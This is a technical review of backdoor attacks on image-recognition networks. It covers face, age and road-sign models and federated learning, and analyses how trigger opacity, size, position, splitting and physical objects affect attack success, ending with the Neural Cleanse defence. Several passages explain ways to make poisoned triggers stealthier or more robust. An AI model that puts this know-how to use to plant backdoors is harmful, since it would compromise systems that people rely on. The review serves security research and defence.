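The photographs in the first group tend to show small faces, which the original network already recognised poorly. Its mistakes were spread over many identities, and almost none were identifications as the future target. After the backdoor was added, accuracy in this group fell by only six points, yet the network identified 32% of the photographs as the target. The original network had probably already misidentified most of these, and the retraining redirected the errors to a single person.

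With 2,622 classes, the false trigger rate would normally be close to zero, but the retraining raised this baseline. It strengthened the connections from the chosen neuron to the target, so the model may choose the target when a small face gives no other identity a high score.

The false trigger rate for the whole test set was probably about 15%. The first group must contain about 40% of the photographs for the network's overall accuracy to be 75%, and weighting the three false trigger rates accordingly gives 15%. On that estimate, the trigger accounts for about 74 of the 89 points of ASR.

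This bias may explain the whole difference between the groups. The gap was wider without the trigger than with it, so overlap may have had no effect. However, the full trigger also narrows the gap by pushing ASR towards its maximum in every group. Covering the mouth as well as the edge of the face made little further difference, and moving the trigger towards the centre, where it should cover more of the face, raised ASR. Covering a face may help this attack by hiding the features that identify the person. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) likewise found that ASR fell as a physical trigger, a black earring, moved off the face.

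Testing on faces that the network recognises well would reduce the bias. *ConFoc* (2020) tested a defence on the same released face networks and used only 40 identities with low error rates, but it did so to start from a network with high accuracy on clean photographs.

Pasquini and Böhme's second test set, by contrast, contained 1,000 photographs of people the network had not been trained to recognise. ASR started close to 100% and fell more slowly than on the first set as the trigger changed. An unfamiliar face doesn't strongly match any identity, so even a damaged trigger can give the target the highest score. ASR may also be high in this test even when the trigger has no effect, because any identity the network assigns to a stranger is wrong, and this network's wrong answers tend to be the target.

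### An age network with a high floor

The backdoor in the age-recognition network makes it assign faces to the youngest age range, 0 to 2 years. Pasquini and Böhme measured an ASR below 85% with the exact trigger, and it never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely removed. This floor distorts the falloff curve, because the trigger accounts for at most about 45 points of the ASR.

Before the attack, this network classified only about 55% of clean photographs correctly. Afterwards, it assigned nearly all the photographs it misclassified to the target class. An error rate of about 45% is therefore enough to produce a floor above 40% without any trigger. Pasquini and Böhme's ASR also counts photographs that belong to the target class, so pictures of infants may raise the floor further. Including them hardly matters for face recognition, where only one of the 2,622 photographs shows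 the target.

Liu and colleagues had reported an ASR of 100% for their main version of the age network. It is unclear why the later measurement was lower. They had built several versions, and one they retrained on additional public data scored 84.9%.

High floors also change the meaning of the 50% mark, which Pasquini and Böhme used to compare alterations. Suppose the trigger never moves a face away from the target. If 15% of faces go there without the trigger, an ASR of 50% means that the trigger has moved 35 of the remaining 85%, or about 41% of them. With a floor of 40%, it has moved only 10 of the remaining 60%, or about 17%. If the ASR falls below 50% only under heavy alteration, the reason may therefore be the network's bias towards the target rather than the backdoor's tolerance of the alteration.

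### Eight volunteers with printed triggers

To test whether the digital results hold for physical objects, Pasquini and Böhme printed the trigger, mounted it on a rigid backing and attached a holder. Eight volunteers sat in front of a webcam in various rooms and lighting conditions. The software first photographed each person without the trigger and added digital triggers to the picture. The volunteers then held up the printed trigger to match a red frame on the screen, which showed the intended position, size and rotation.

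This gave pairs of pictures with the same person and alteration, one with a digital trigger and one with a printed trigger. The attack success rate was similar for both. The network was generally less confident with the printed trigger, though the size of the drop varied between people. For one volunteer, confidence was lower with the printed trigger even in its standard position. For another, confidence with the two triggers matched in that position and diverged only once the alteration reached a moderate strength.

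The result supports using digital alterations to stand in for physical ones, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The network had not been trained on any of the volunteers' faces, and in the digital tests the attack worked more often on such faces. The red frame also removed most of the placement error an attacker would face at a real camera. The printed card was also opaque, whereas the digital trigger had an opacity of only 0.7, and the extra opacity may have made up for some of the detail lost in printing and photography.

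### Why the small patch seemed more fragile

Pasquini and Böhme found no visually imperceptible alteration that reduced ASR below 50%, and called the attack somewhat robust. By contrast, shifting the 3×3 patch by two or three pixels was enough to reduce ASR below 50%, but the experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect tolerance to such changes.

| | Li and colleagues | Pasquini and Böhme |
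|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 32×32 pixels | 224×224 pixels |
| Trigger size | 3×3 pixels, 0.9% of the picture | about 59×59 pixels, 7% of the picture |
| Trigger appearance | opaque, black and grey | patterned, 0.7 opacity |
| How the backdoor was planted | poisoned training images | trigger computed from a finished network, later layers retrained |
| Number of classes | 10 | 2,622 |
| ASR, exact trigger | 100% | 89% |
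| ASR, no trigger (estimated) | about 1% | about 15% |

The difference in trigger size alone makes the two shifts hard to compare. A three-pixel shift moves the small patch by its full width but the face trigger by only 5% of its width. A 21-pixel shift, which is proportional to three pixels in the smaller picture, would still leave 64% of the face trigger's original area covered. The face trigger would have to move 59 pixels, more than a quarter of the picture's width, to lose all overlap with its original position.

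Surviving imperceptible changes is also an easy standard to meet, because changes that are common in practice can be plainly visible, such as holding the card too far from the camera or covering its middle with a thumb. Pasquini and Böhme concluded that misplacement and partial occlusion limit the attack. Their result shows that the backdoor survives invisible changes, but it could still fail in everyday use.

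The larger trigger's apparent tolerance is probably due partly to its size and partly to the network's bias towards the target, but these experiments cannot separate the two. To find out how much is due to size, researchers could plant the same pattern at several sizes, move each copy by the same fraction of its own width and subtract the false trigger rate.

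## Triggers trained faint or in pieces and tested whole

Shrinking, darkening or partly covering a trigger after training usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR). An attacker can instead train the model on a faint or incomplete trigger and use the full one at test time. The poisoned images then look less suspicious, and the test-time trigger is stronger than any in the training data.

### A faint pattern blended into faces

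Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, trained DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They added as many as 1,154 images of other faces to the training data, all labelled as one target person, with a faint picture laid over the whole of each image. The picture was either the cartoon character Hello Kitty or a fixed pattern of random noise.

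| Pattern and training opacity | Poisoned images | ASR at opacity 0.1 | ASR at 0.2 | ASR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty, 0.02 | 1,154 | 94.0% | 99.9% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty, 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty, 0.05 | 1,154 | 94.2% | 99.99% | not reported |
| Noise, 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
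| Noise, 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Noise, 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Noise, 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

Each row shows one network tested at two or three opacities, so it is a true falloff curve, though one with few points. ASR rose with opacity in every row. The networks also assigned the pattern to the target every time it appeared without a face.

The attack worked better when the trigger was more opaque at test time than in training, and worse when it was fainter. After training on 115 faces overlaid with noise at an opacity of 0.1, the network classified only 3.4% of other faces with the same overlay as the target, but 68.9% when the opacity was raised to 0.5. With 1,154 images and a training opacity of 0.2, halving the opacity at test time cut the attack success rate from 93.2% to 14.2%.

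In that last network, 79% of faces switched between opacities of 0.1 and 0.2. The thresholds were far more spread out in the network trained on 115 faces at 0.1. About a third of faces switched between 0.1 and 0.2, a little under a third switched between 0.2 and 0.5, and the rest had not switched by 0.5. The same pattern on the same architecture can therefore give a steep curve or a shallow one, depending on how the attacker trained the network.

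These thresholds are stricter than usual, because Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the network gave the target a probability above 85%. Some of the failures at low opacity may therefore have been faces for which the target already had the highest score. Clean faces misidentified as the target are unlikely to affect the results much. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned network's 97.8%, except after training on 1,154 images with Hello Kitty at 0.02, when it fell to 95.6%. Even if that network had identified every misclassified clean face as the target, the false trigger rate would have been about 4%.

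A second experiment digitally added glasses at 0.2 opacity for training and full opacity for testing. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an ASR above 90%, about the same as training on opaque sunglasses. With the same number of images, medium-sized black-framed reading glasses reached about 90% after opaque training, but even the large size reached only 7.25% after faint training. With 577 images, every pair of glasses exceeded 90%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

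When Chen and colleagues substituted other patterns or other glasses, ASR was 0%, even without the 85% requirement, so the networks were not simply reacting to any strong overlay. The faintly trained backdoor worked on camera photographs only when the training data included photographs of people wearing the actual glasses as well as the faint digital copies.

### Why a pattern learned faintly works better when shown strongly

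Raising the opacity of an overlay from 0.1 to 0.5 pushes the model toward the target label in two ways. It makes the pattern five times as strong, and it fades the face from 90% of its original contrast to 50%, which weakens the evidence for the true person.

Clean training images have no overlay and carry ordinary labels, which pushes the network to require some minimum amount of the pattern before it assigns the target label. But no training image combines a strong overlay with an ordinary label, so training does not penalize the network for assigning the target label at higher opacities.

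*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why a trigger can fail even at the strength used in training. It treats the trigger as a fixed shift added to each poisoned input, and finds that the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the shift, and the distribution of clean data. The best direction is the one in which clean data become rare most quickly, because poisoned inputs then land where few clean inputs have a conflicting label.

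Their analysis assumes the same trigger in training and testing, but a simple case extends it to a mismatch. Suppose that clean inputs outside the target class follow a bell curve centred on 0 along the trigger's direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger moves poisoned inputs to a second bell curve, centred on the training strength d. If a share ρ of the data is poisoned, the best possible classifier gives an input the target label wherever poisoned inputs outnumber clean ones. For a typical input, this happens when the test strength a satisfies

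a > d/2 + ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)/d

The first term rises with the training strength, because a stronger training trigger moves the boundary further from the clean data. The second term arises because poisoned inputs are rare. When the trigger is faint, the two bell curves overlap, and clean inputs outnumber poisoned ones across most of the overlap. The table gives the test strength at which a typical input switches.

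| Share of data poisoned | Trained at strength 2 | Trained at strength 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.5 |

With 1% poisoning, a trigger trained at strength 2 fails on a typical input at that strength but works above 3.3. In the noise experiment, the overlay likewise had little effect at its training opacity and far more at higher opacity.

The formula also suggests that training on a faint trigger should help only when there are enough poisoned images, and the noise results fit this too. At a test opacity of 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 did worse than the one trained at 0.2 with 115 poisoned images (38.5% against 53.7%), but better with 577 (85.9% against 75.0%).

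The formula does not fit the results completely. It implies that the network with the lower threshold should have the higher ASR at every opacity, but with 115 images, the network trained at 0.1 had a slightly higher ASR at an opacity of 0.1 and a lower ASR at 0.2 and 0.5. Real networks may differ in the spread of their thresholds as well as the centre.

A statistical limit also does not determine which triggers a particular network learns easily. DeepID needed a higher training opacity for random noise than for Hello Kitty, even though photographs of faces rarely vary the way noise does, which should make noise an excellent trigger. The ranking reversed on VGG-Face, when Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Noise gave an ASR of 99.9% with 11 poisoned images (trained at 0.2, tested at 0.5), while Hello Kitty needed 1,154 images to reach 92.7% (trained at 0.05, tested at 0.2).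 The opacities differ, so this is not a clean comparison, but the features a network already has seem to matter a great deal.

### One trigger divided among several participants

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, so a dishonest participant can train its copy on poisoned examples. In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a trigger among several such participants. For images, the whole trigger was four short white bars near the top left corner, and each of four attackers trained on only one of them.

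The whole trigger had a higher ASR than any single bar, although no participant had trained on it. For example, the model still classified a handwritten 8 and a handwritten 5 correctly when they carried any one bar, but classified both as 2, the target, when they carried all four. However, that model was only about six rounds into the attack, and the whole trigger became effective sooner than its pieces did.

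Xie and colleagues reported no results for two or three bars together. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, later tested all 15 combinations of four bars. They trained 60 models in which each attacker used one bar and 60 in which the same four attackers all used the whole trigger. The table gives the ASR of the most effective single bar as a fraction of the whole trigger's ASR. Each figure is a median over models in which the whole trigger reached at least 50% ASR.

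| Dataset and network | Trained on single bars | Trained on the whole trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), fully connected | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| All models | 0.86 | 0.19 |

A single bar that had served as a complete trigger in training worked nearly as well as a complete trigger at test time. In 19 of the 60 models trained on single bars, one bar alone reached an ASR of 80%, but no single bar did so in any model trained on the whole trigger. Covering three of the four bars would therefore disable most of the attack in models trained on the whole trigger but little of it in models trained on single bars, even though the complete trigger is the same for both. These figures use the best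 of the four bars, so a bar chosen at random would do somewhat worse.

Incomplete sets also had some effect in models trained on the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues found no model in which the whole trigger reached 80% while every incomplete set stayed at or below 20%. The whole trigger reached 80% in 57 of the 60 models trained on it, so at least one incomplete set must have exceeded 20% in each of those 57.

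A defence that stops the whole trigger could in principle leave a single piece working. Lian and colleagues examined 15 papers that used the divided attack to test defences or compare attacks, and none reported ASR for individual pieces. In their own tests of three ways to repair a model, no piece still worked once the whole trigger had failed.

### Dividing the trigger or adding attackers

Xie and colleagues concluded that dividing the trigger made the attack stronger and longer-lasting. But their main comparison was between several attackers who each used a piece of the trigger and one attacker who used the whole trigger. They kept the total number of altered pixels similar, but the several attackers sent more poisoned changes to the server than the single attacker did.

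Lian and colleagues separated the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of adding poisoned updates by giving the whole trigger to each of the same four attackers. In a partial reproduction of the original attack on CIFAR-10, they measured ASR after 100 further rounds of honest training, which gradually weakens a backdoor. Four attackers with pieces retained 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker with the whole trigger, as Xie and colleagues would have expected, but four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more. Most of the advantage therefore came from the additional poisoned updates.

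Xie and colleagues also varied the size, spacing and position of the bars, training a new model each time, so these results show how well models learn and retain a backdoor, not how well a trained backdoor tolerates a changed trigger. Lengthening the bars raised ASR up to a point, then made little difference. On MNIST, bars one pixel long were too small to work well. Bars near the middle of a digit were less effective than bars near a corner, probably because ordinary classification depends on the central pixels. With no gaps between the bars, the attack still worked on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but honest training erased it sooner.

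The evidence on wide spacing conflicts. When Xie and colleagues put one bar in each corner of the image, ASR was low, which they attributed to convolutional filters being too small to connect distant bars. But when Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the corners on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the divided attack's ASR after 100 honest rounds rose by 28.5 points, putting it 16.6 points ahead of the whole trigger in the same layout. On the small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the divided corner trigger trailed the whole one by about 63 points, although longer training by the attackers might have narrowed that gap, as it did for closely spaced bars.

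Differences between the attacks may explain the conflict. In the spacing test by Xie and colleagues, each attacker sent one greatly magnified change, while the corner tests by Lian and colleagues used repeated changes of ordinary size. The corner results on CIFAR-10 suggest that a model can learn the bars without a filter that covers all of them at once.

Other attacks vary which pieces of the trigger appear during training. Some leave random parts of the trigger out of the poisoned images, which keeps them closer to clean ones, and show the complete trigger at test time. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) gives participants different combinations of pieces instead of one piece each, and also tests with the whole trigger. When Lian and colleagues compared a version of this attack with 14 attackers who all used the whole trigger, the combinations raised ASR by 0.2 to 9.1 points. Increasing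 the number of attackers from one to 14 raised ASR by 49 to 83 points.

### Adding up the pieces

A simple explanation for these results is that each visible piece of the trigger adds a fixed amount to the target class's score. The model's prediction switches to the target once the pieces together add more than the true class's lead over the target on the clean image.

Suppose a trigger has four equal pieces and is tested on ten images. In the first column of results below, each piece gives the target 3 points, and the leads run from 2.5 to 11.5 in steps of 1. Two pieces give the target 6 points, which overcomes the leads of four images (2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5), so ASR is 40%. In the second column, each piece still adds 3 points, but all ten leads are between 7 and 8. In the third, the leads are the same as in the first, but each piece adds 10 points.

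| Pieces shown | 3 points each, leads from 2.5 to 11.5 | 3 points each, leads between 7 and 8 | 10 points each, leads from 2.5 to 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first and third columns resemble the models trained on the whole trigger and on single bars. In the second column, the leads are bunched like the thresholds in the earlier example, so simple addition could produce a sudden jump. Simple addition could also explain a model that needed all four pieces, if the leads all fell between 9 and 12 points.

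The most direct way to test whether the effects of trigger pieces add is to record scores instead of labels. If two pieces each raise the target's score relative to the true class by 3 points, together they should raise it by 6. A combined rise of 1 or 15 would show that the effects don't add, as would a piece that raises the score alone but lowers it when another piece is present.

Labels recorded for each image can also refute the assumption that the pieces' contributions add. Suppose that pieces A and B together switch an image's label, and that C and D together also switch it. The four contributions must then total more than twice the lead. But if A with C and B with D both fail to switch the same image, the total can be no more than twice the lead. This contradiction would show that the model responds to particular pairings. Average ASRs cannot show this because they pool images with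 different leads.

The statistical framework gives some support to the idea that the effects of trigger pieces add up, but only for models trained on the whole trigger. The bell-curve case can be extended to a trigger of four pieces, each of which shifts the input by three standard deviations in a direction of its own. For the best possible classifier, the evidence for the target label is the logarithm of how much likelier an input is under the poisoned distribution than under the clean one. After training on the whole trigger, this evidence is −9 for a typical input with one piece, 0 with two, 9 with three and 18 with all four, so each piece adds 9. With 10% of the data poisoned, the classifier switches to the target label at 2.2, which a typical input passes when the third piece is added.

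When the model is trained on separate pieces instead, the poisoned data form four clusters, one for each piece, and an input near any cluster is suspicious. One piece gives 3.1 units of evidence, which is enough to switch the label. All four give only 4.5, because the best classifier treats the pieces as alternatives.

This agrees with the high ASR of single bars in the models of Lian and colleagues, where the complete trigger added a median of only 13.2 points to the best bar's ASR. However, strong pieces whose effects add up would produce similar figures, because ASR cannot exceed 100% (see the third column of the table). The target's score could distinguish the two explanations, since the second bar should raise it about as much as the first did if the effects add up, and far less if the bars are alternatives.

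*Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) proposes a different way of dividing triggers and gives a general upper bound on the strength of each piece. It defines a trigger's strength as the average distance it moves the network's internal features, and concludes that one of n pieces has at most the whole trigger's strength divided by a power of n. The proof assumes that a piece moves the features no further than the whole trigger does when faded to 1/n of its intensity.

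Keeping a quarter of a trigger and fading the whole trigger to a quarter of its strength are different tests, and a model may respond much more strongly in the first than in the second. Suppose a trigger has four bars, each with a contrast of 8, and each bar feeds a separate neuron that outputs the amount by which the contrast exceeds 5. One bar at full strength produces an output of 3. All four bars at a quarter of their strength have a contrast of 2 each and produce no output.

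## Worn objects as triggers in photographs of faces

A pair of sunglasses looks slightly different in every photograph because the wearer turns, the light changes, and the frames sit higher on some noses than on others. A backdoor triggered by a worn object therefore has to tolerate some variation. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Emily Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven ordinary objects. Of their 3,205 photographs, 2,670 showed one of the objects.

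They started from three networks trained to recognise faces and retrained the last two layers of each to identify the volunteers. A quarter of the training photographs showed the trigger object and were labelled with the target person's name. The table gives ASR, averaged over networks with each volunteer in turn as the target, and clean accuracy in brackets.

| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
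|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

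Networks without a backdoor scored only about 10%, so the floor is low, and six of the seven objects worked well.

These figures pool every angle and lighting condition, so they don't show how ASR falls off as either one changes. The test photographs also showed the same ten people as the training photographs, which Wenger and colleagues had randomly flipped, rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to 10% of the picture. Training had therefore covered much of the kind of variation seen at test time. In a small extra test on video filmed in new surroundings, the bandana still had an ASR of 95%.

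### Why the earrings failed

Even when photographs poisoned with earrings made up 40% of the training set, ASR on VGG16 reached only 80%, and clean accuracy fell to 75%. Size is unlikely to explain the earrings' poor performance, because the tattoos were about as small and worked far better. The remaining possible causes are the earrings' appearance and their position beside the face.

To separate the two, Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck. They then trained new networks on the edited photographs.

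| Object and network | ASR, on the face | ASR, off the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings, VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 91% |
| Earrings, ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 88% |
| Earrings, DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 63% |
| Bandana, VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 93% |
| Bandana, ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 66% |
| Bandana, DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 64% |
| Sunglasses, VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 90% |
| Sunglasses, ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 78% |
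| Sunglasses, DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 82% |

An earring in the middle of the face worked as well as sunglasses, so its appearance was not the problem. With VGG16, all three objects were also clearly less effective as triggers when placed off the face.

DenseNet fits less well, since its off-face ASR stayed between 86% and 100%. Part of this is due to false triggers, because networks trained on off-face objects tended to misclassify clean photographs as the target. At a clean accuracy of 63%, up to about 40% of other people's clean photographs could have been misclassified this way. For sunglasses, however, such errors can account for at most 20 points of DenseNet's 100% ASR. That network seems to have learned a trigger worn on the neck, an exception to the paper's conclusion that off-face triggers fail.

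Wenger and colleagues suggest that the lost accuracy and the weak trigger have the same cause. The poisoned photographs are labeled with the wrong name. If the network gets little information from the earrings, it learns to associate that name with facial features in those photographs, which also appear in clean photographs of the same people.

They also computed activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a classification. For a network trained with earrings as the trigger, the maps highlighted parts of the face whether or not the person wore them. The training method may have contributed to this, because all but the last two layers came from networks trained to tell faces apart, and those layers may pass on little information about ears and necks. Retraining every layer would show whether earrings are a poor trigger in general or only for this method.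 A trigger beside the face can work, as did the printed square that Pasquini and Böhme tested, though its designers had tailored it to that network.

### Triggers never learned and triggers no longer recognised

In a finer test, Wenger and colleagues placed the earring at various angles and distances from the centre of the face. The attack success rate fell as the distance grew. They trained three new networks for every position, though, so the result shows where networks can learn an earring as a trigger, not how a trained network's response weakens as the earring moves.

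The earring networks did poorly even when the earrings were exactly where they had been in training, which means the networks had never learned the trigger reliably. The networks trained on the 3×3 corner patch had learned it perfectly but stopped responding when it moved. Wenger and colleagues did not test a worn object for this second kind of failure, which would mean training a network on photographs of people wearing sunglasses normally, then giving it photographs of people with the sunglasses pushed up into their hair.

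In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran a digital version of that test on an object detector, a network that finds and labels every object in a picture. They trained it with a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner of 640×640 pictures, then resized the patch without retraining. ASR was 87% at the trained size and lower when the patch was larger or smaller.

Position mattered even more. With patches 10 to 40 pixels wide, each tested on a detector trained with that size, ASR averaged about 4% over 144 positions across the picture. Within 80 pixels of the corner, the average was 12.8% for a 10-pixel patch and 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. This comparison favors larger patches, because a 50-pixel patch can move only 30 pixels within that region and so always overlaps its original position, while a 10-pixel patch can move 70. The DETOUR attack tries to make the backdoor less dependent on position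 and size by replacing the patch with a mug photographed from several angles and pasting it into the training pictures at various sizes and positions.

### Blur, compression, noise and digital copies

Wenger and colleagues altered the finished photographs without retraining, adding blur, JPEG compression and random noise of increasing strength. Sunglasses and bandanas kept a high ASR under several distortions that noticeably reduced clean accuracy. For some of the smaller objects, ASR and clean accuracy gradually fell together. Large objects probably survive because blur and noise destroy fine detail first, and a bandana is recognisable without it. Some of the successes counted in the high ASRs might also be due to the distortion rather than the trigger, since the paper doesn't report how many distorted photographs without a trigger were classified as the target.

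Another mismatch arises when an attacker has no photographs of people wearing the object and pastes digital copies onto faces instead. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on digital sunglasses and bandanas, then tested them on people wearing the real ones. ASR was about the same as with digital copies. Chen and colleagues also had to include real glasses in the training data, perhaps because their digital ones were so faint.

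Road signs gave less consistent results. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, trained detectors to overlook signs carrying a digital blue square, then tested them on photographs of signs with real squares attached. The share of signs overlooked fell from 93.8% with digital squares to 59.6% with real ones for one detector, and from 97.8% to 85.2% for another. The two tests used different sets of road photographs, so the change of trigger may not explain the whole drop.

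### Similar objects that set off the backdoor

Similar objects that other people own can set off a physical trigger's backdoor, a problem that arbitrary pixel patterns mostly avoid. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery, and tested the backdoored networks on the pictures. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often.

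The sunglasses backdoor was far more selective. The same accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which taught the network that glasses alone do not indicate the target.

When Wenger and colleagues removed these three people and trained new networks on the other seven, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. The average success rate for the 26 other accessories rose above 50%, although most of them look nothing like sunglasses. Without counterexamples, almost any addition to the face seems to have been enough to activate the backdoor.

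The poisoned photographs were of the same kind in both cases, so how closely an object must match the trigger depends heavily on the clean data. An attacker can exploit this by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Wenger and colleagues added photographs of five other bandanas, which greatly reduced the bandana's false triggers but did not eliminate them.

### A search for accessories that activate a face network

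A defender can use the same imprecision to find a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) planted backdoors in 50 networks, using a different pair of sunglasses, hat, mask, bow tie or false moustache for each. They then collected pictures of 50 similar but not identical accessories, such as another model of red sunglasses. They posted the paper in June 2025, but a conference had accepted it in 2021, so its networks and methods date from 2021 or earlier.

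For each network, they computed a raw pattern that made the network identify clean photographs as the target person. They compared each accessory with this pattern to find the accessory's best position and size, then pasted it there on clean faces and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

The best accessory had an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% in 46 of the 50 networks, and its average ASR across all 50 was 94.4%. The five most effective accessories included one of the same type and colour as the planted trigger in only 37 networks. In at least nine networks, therefore, an accessory that differed from the trigger in type or colour still had an ASR above 80%.

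The 92% comes from taking the best of 50 candidates, each in a favourable position, so it does not mean that 92% of near matches work. Someone who happens to wear similar sunglasses is a single candidate. That may be why Chen and colleagues, who used the same network design and collection of faces, measured an ASR of 0% when they substituted other glasses. Raj and colleagues also pasted the accessories on digitally rather than photographing people wearing them.

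Some of the accessories might have worked on a network with no backdoor. When Raj and colleagues used the search to detect backdoors, at a threshold of 80% ASR, it flagged 94% of the backdoored networks but also half of the clean ones. Some accessory made each of those clean networks classify most photographs as one person, though nobody had planted a trigger. However, the detector checked all 1,283 identities, while the main experiment tested only the attacker's target. A randomly chosen identity would rarely have an unplanted trigger, so most of the near matches probably did activate the planted backdoor.

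Ten more networks had a trigger made of two objects, such as a hat and a bow tie. Their training data included photographs that showed only one of the objects and were labelled with the correct name. ASR was 99.95% with both objects and 1.2% with one. This drop was much larger than in the networks trained on four bars together, whose training data had no incomplete triggers with correct labels.

Substitutes for both objects still triggered the backdoor in the same networks. For eight of the ten networks, the search found a pair with an ASR above 80%, but the pair matched the planted objects in only two. In one case, a pair in slightly different colours reached 99.7%. The correctly labelled photographs had trained the networks to require both a hat and a bow tie, but not a particular hat or bow tie.

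### Road signs and T-shirts seen from farther away

Distance changes how large a worn object appears and how much detail a camera can record. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) used a blue T-shirt to make detectors overlook the person wearing it. In 19 test videos with about 11,800 frames, distance and lighting affected the attack more than angle, movement or folds in the cloth. Even so, the average attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 98% in nearly all the general scenarios for three of the four detectors.

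*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a trigger on road signs from different distances. The trigger was a heart drawn in ink that is invisible until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. At 5 metres from a sign 60 centimetres wide, the attack succeeded in at least 94% of 104 photographs, across four models and three attack goals. The success rate stayed high as the camera moved back, then dropped markedly beyond 20 metres.

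Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the sign becoming too small in the picture for the models to classify accurately. If so, the limit comes from the camera and the models' general ability to recognise signs, and the backdoor itself could tolerate greater distances. They had also trained the models on photographs of the glowing heart at different distances and lamp strengths, and used computer-generated images to fill the gaps between them. In their view, the 20-metre limit gives a driver little protection, because a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to read it.

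## Reconstructed triggers smaller than the planted one

The accessory search by Raj and colleagues started from a raw pattern computed from the network, without using the planted trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2019) introduced the standard way to compute such a reconstructed trigger. The method requires the trained network and some clean, correctly labelled images, but no poisoned data. In six backdoored networks, every reconstructed trigger was smaller than the planted one, in one case by more than 90%, and still worked on nearly every image.

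### Searching for the smallest pattern that works

A backdoor reduces how much of an image has to change for a network to assign it to the target class. To make a network without a backdoor label every road sign as a speed limit, a single pattern normally has to cover a large part of the picture. If the network has a backdoor for that class triggered by a 4×4 square, 16 pixels are enough. When the planted trigger works on practically every image, the smallest pattern that does the same can't be larger than the planted trigger.

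Wang and colleagues describe a trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel an opacity. In this notation, the earlier formula for stamping a trigger on an image x becomes

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

To find the smallest trigger for a class y, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Stamp a trial mask and pattern on clean images and run them through the network f.
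2. Compute ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ‖m‖₁. The first term is large when the network gives class y a low probability. The second is a penalty on size, where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
3. Change m and Δ slightly in the direction that lowers this total, leave the network's weights alone, and repeat.
4. Adjust λ along the way so that the trigger sends more than 99% of the clean images to y.

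The defender repeats the search for every class and looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. Suppose seven classes have mask sizes of 15, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 20. Multiplying 20 by 1.4826, a standard correction for bell-shaped data, gives about 30. The smallest mask is 85 below the median, so its anomaly index is 85/30, or about 2.9. Wang and colleagues flag small masks with an index above 2.

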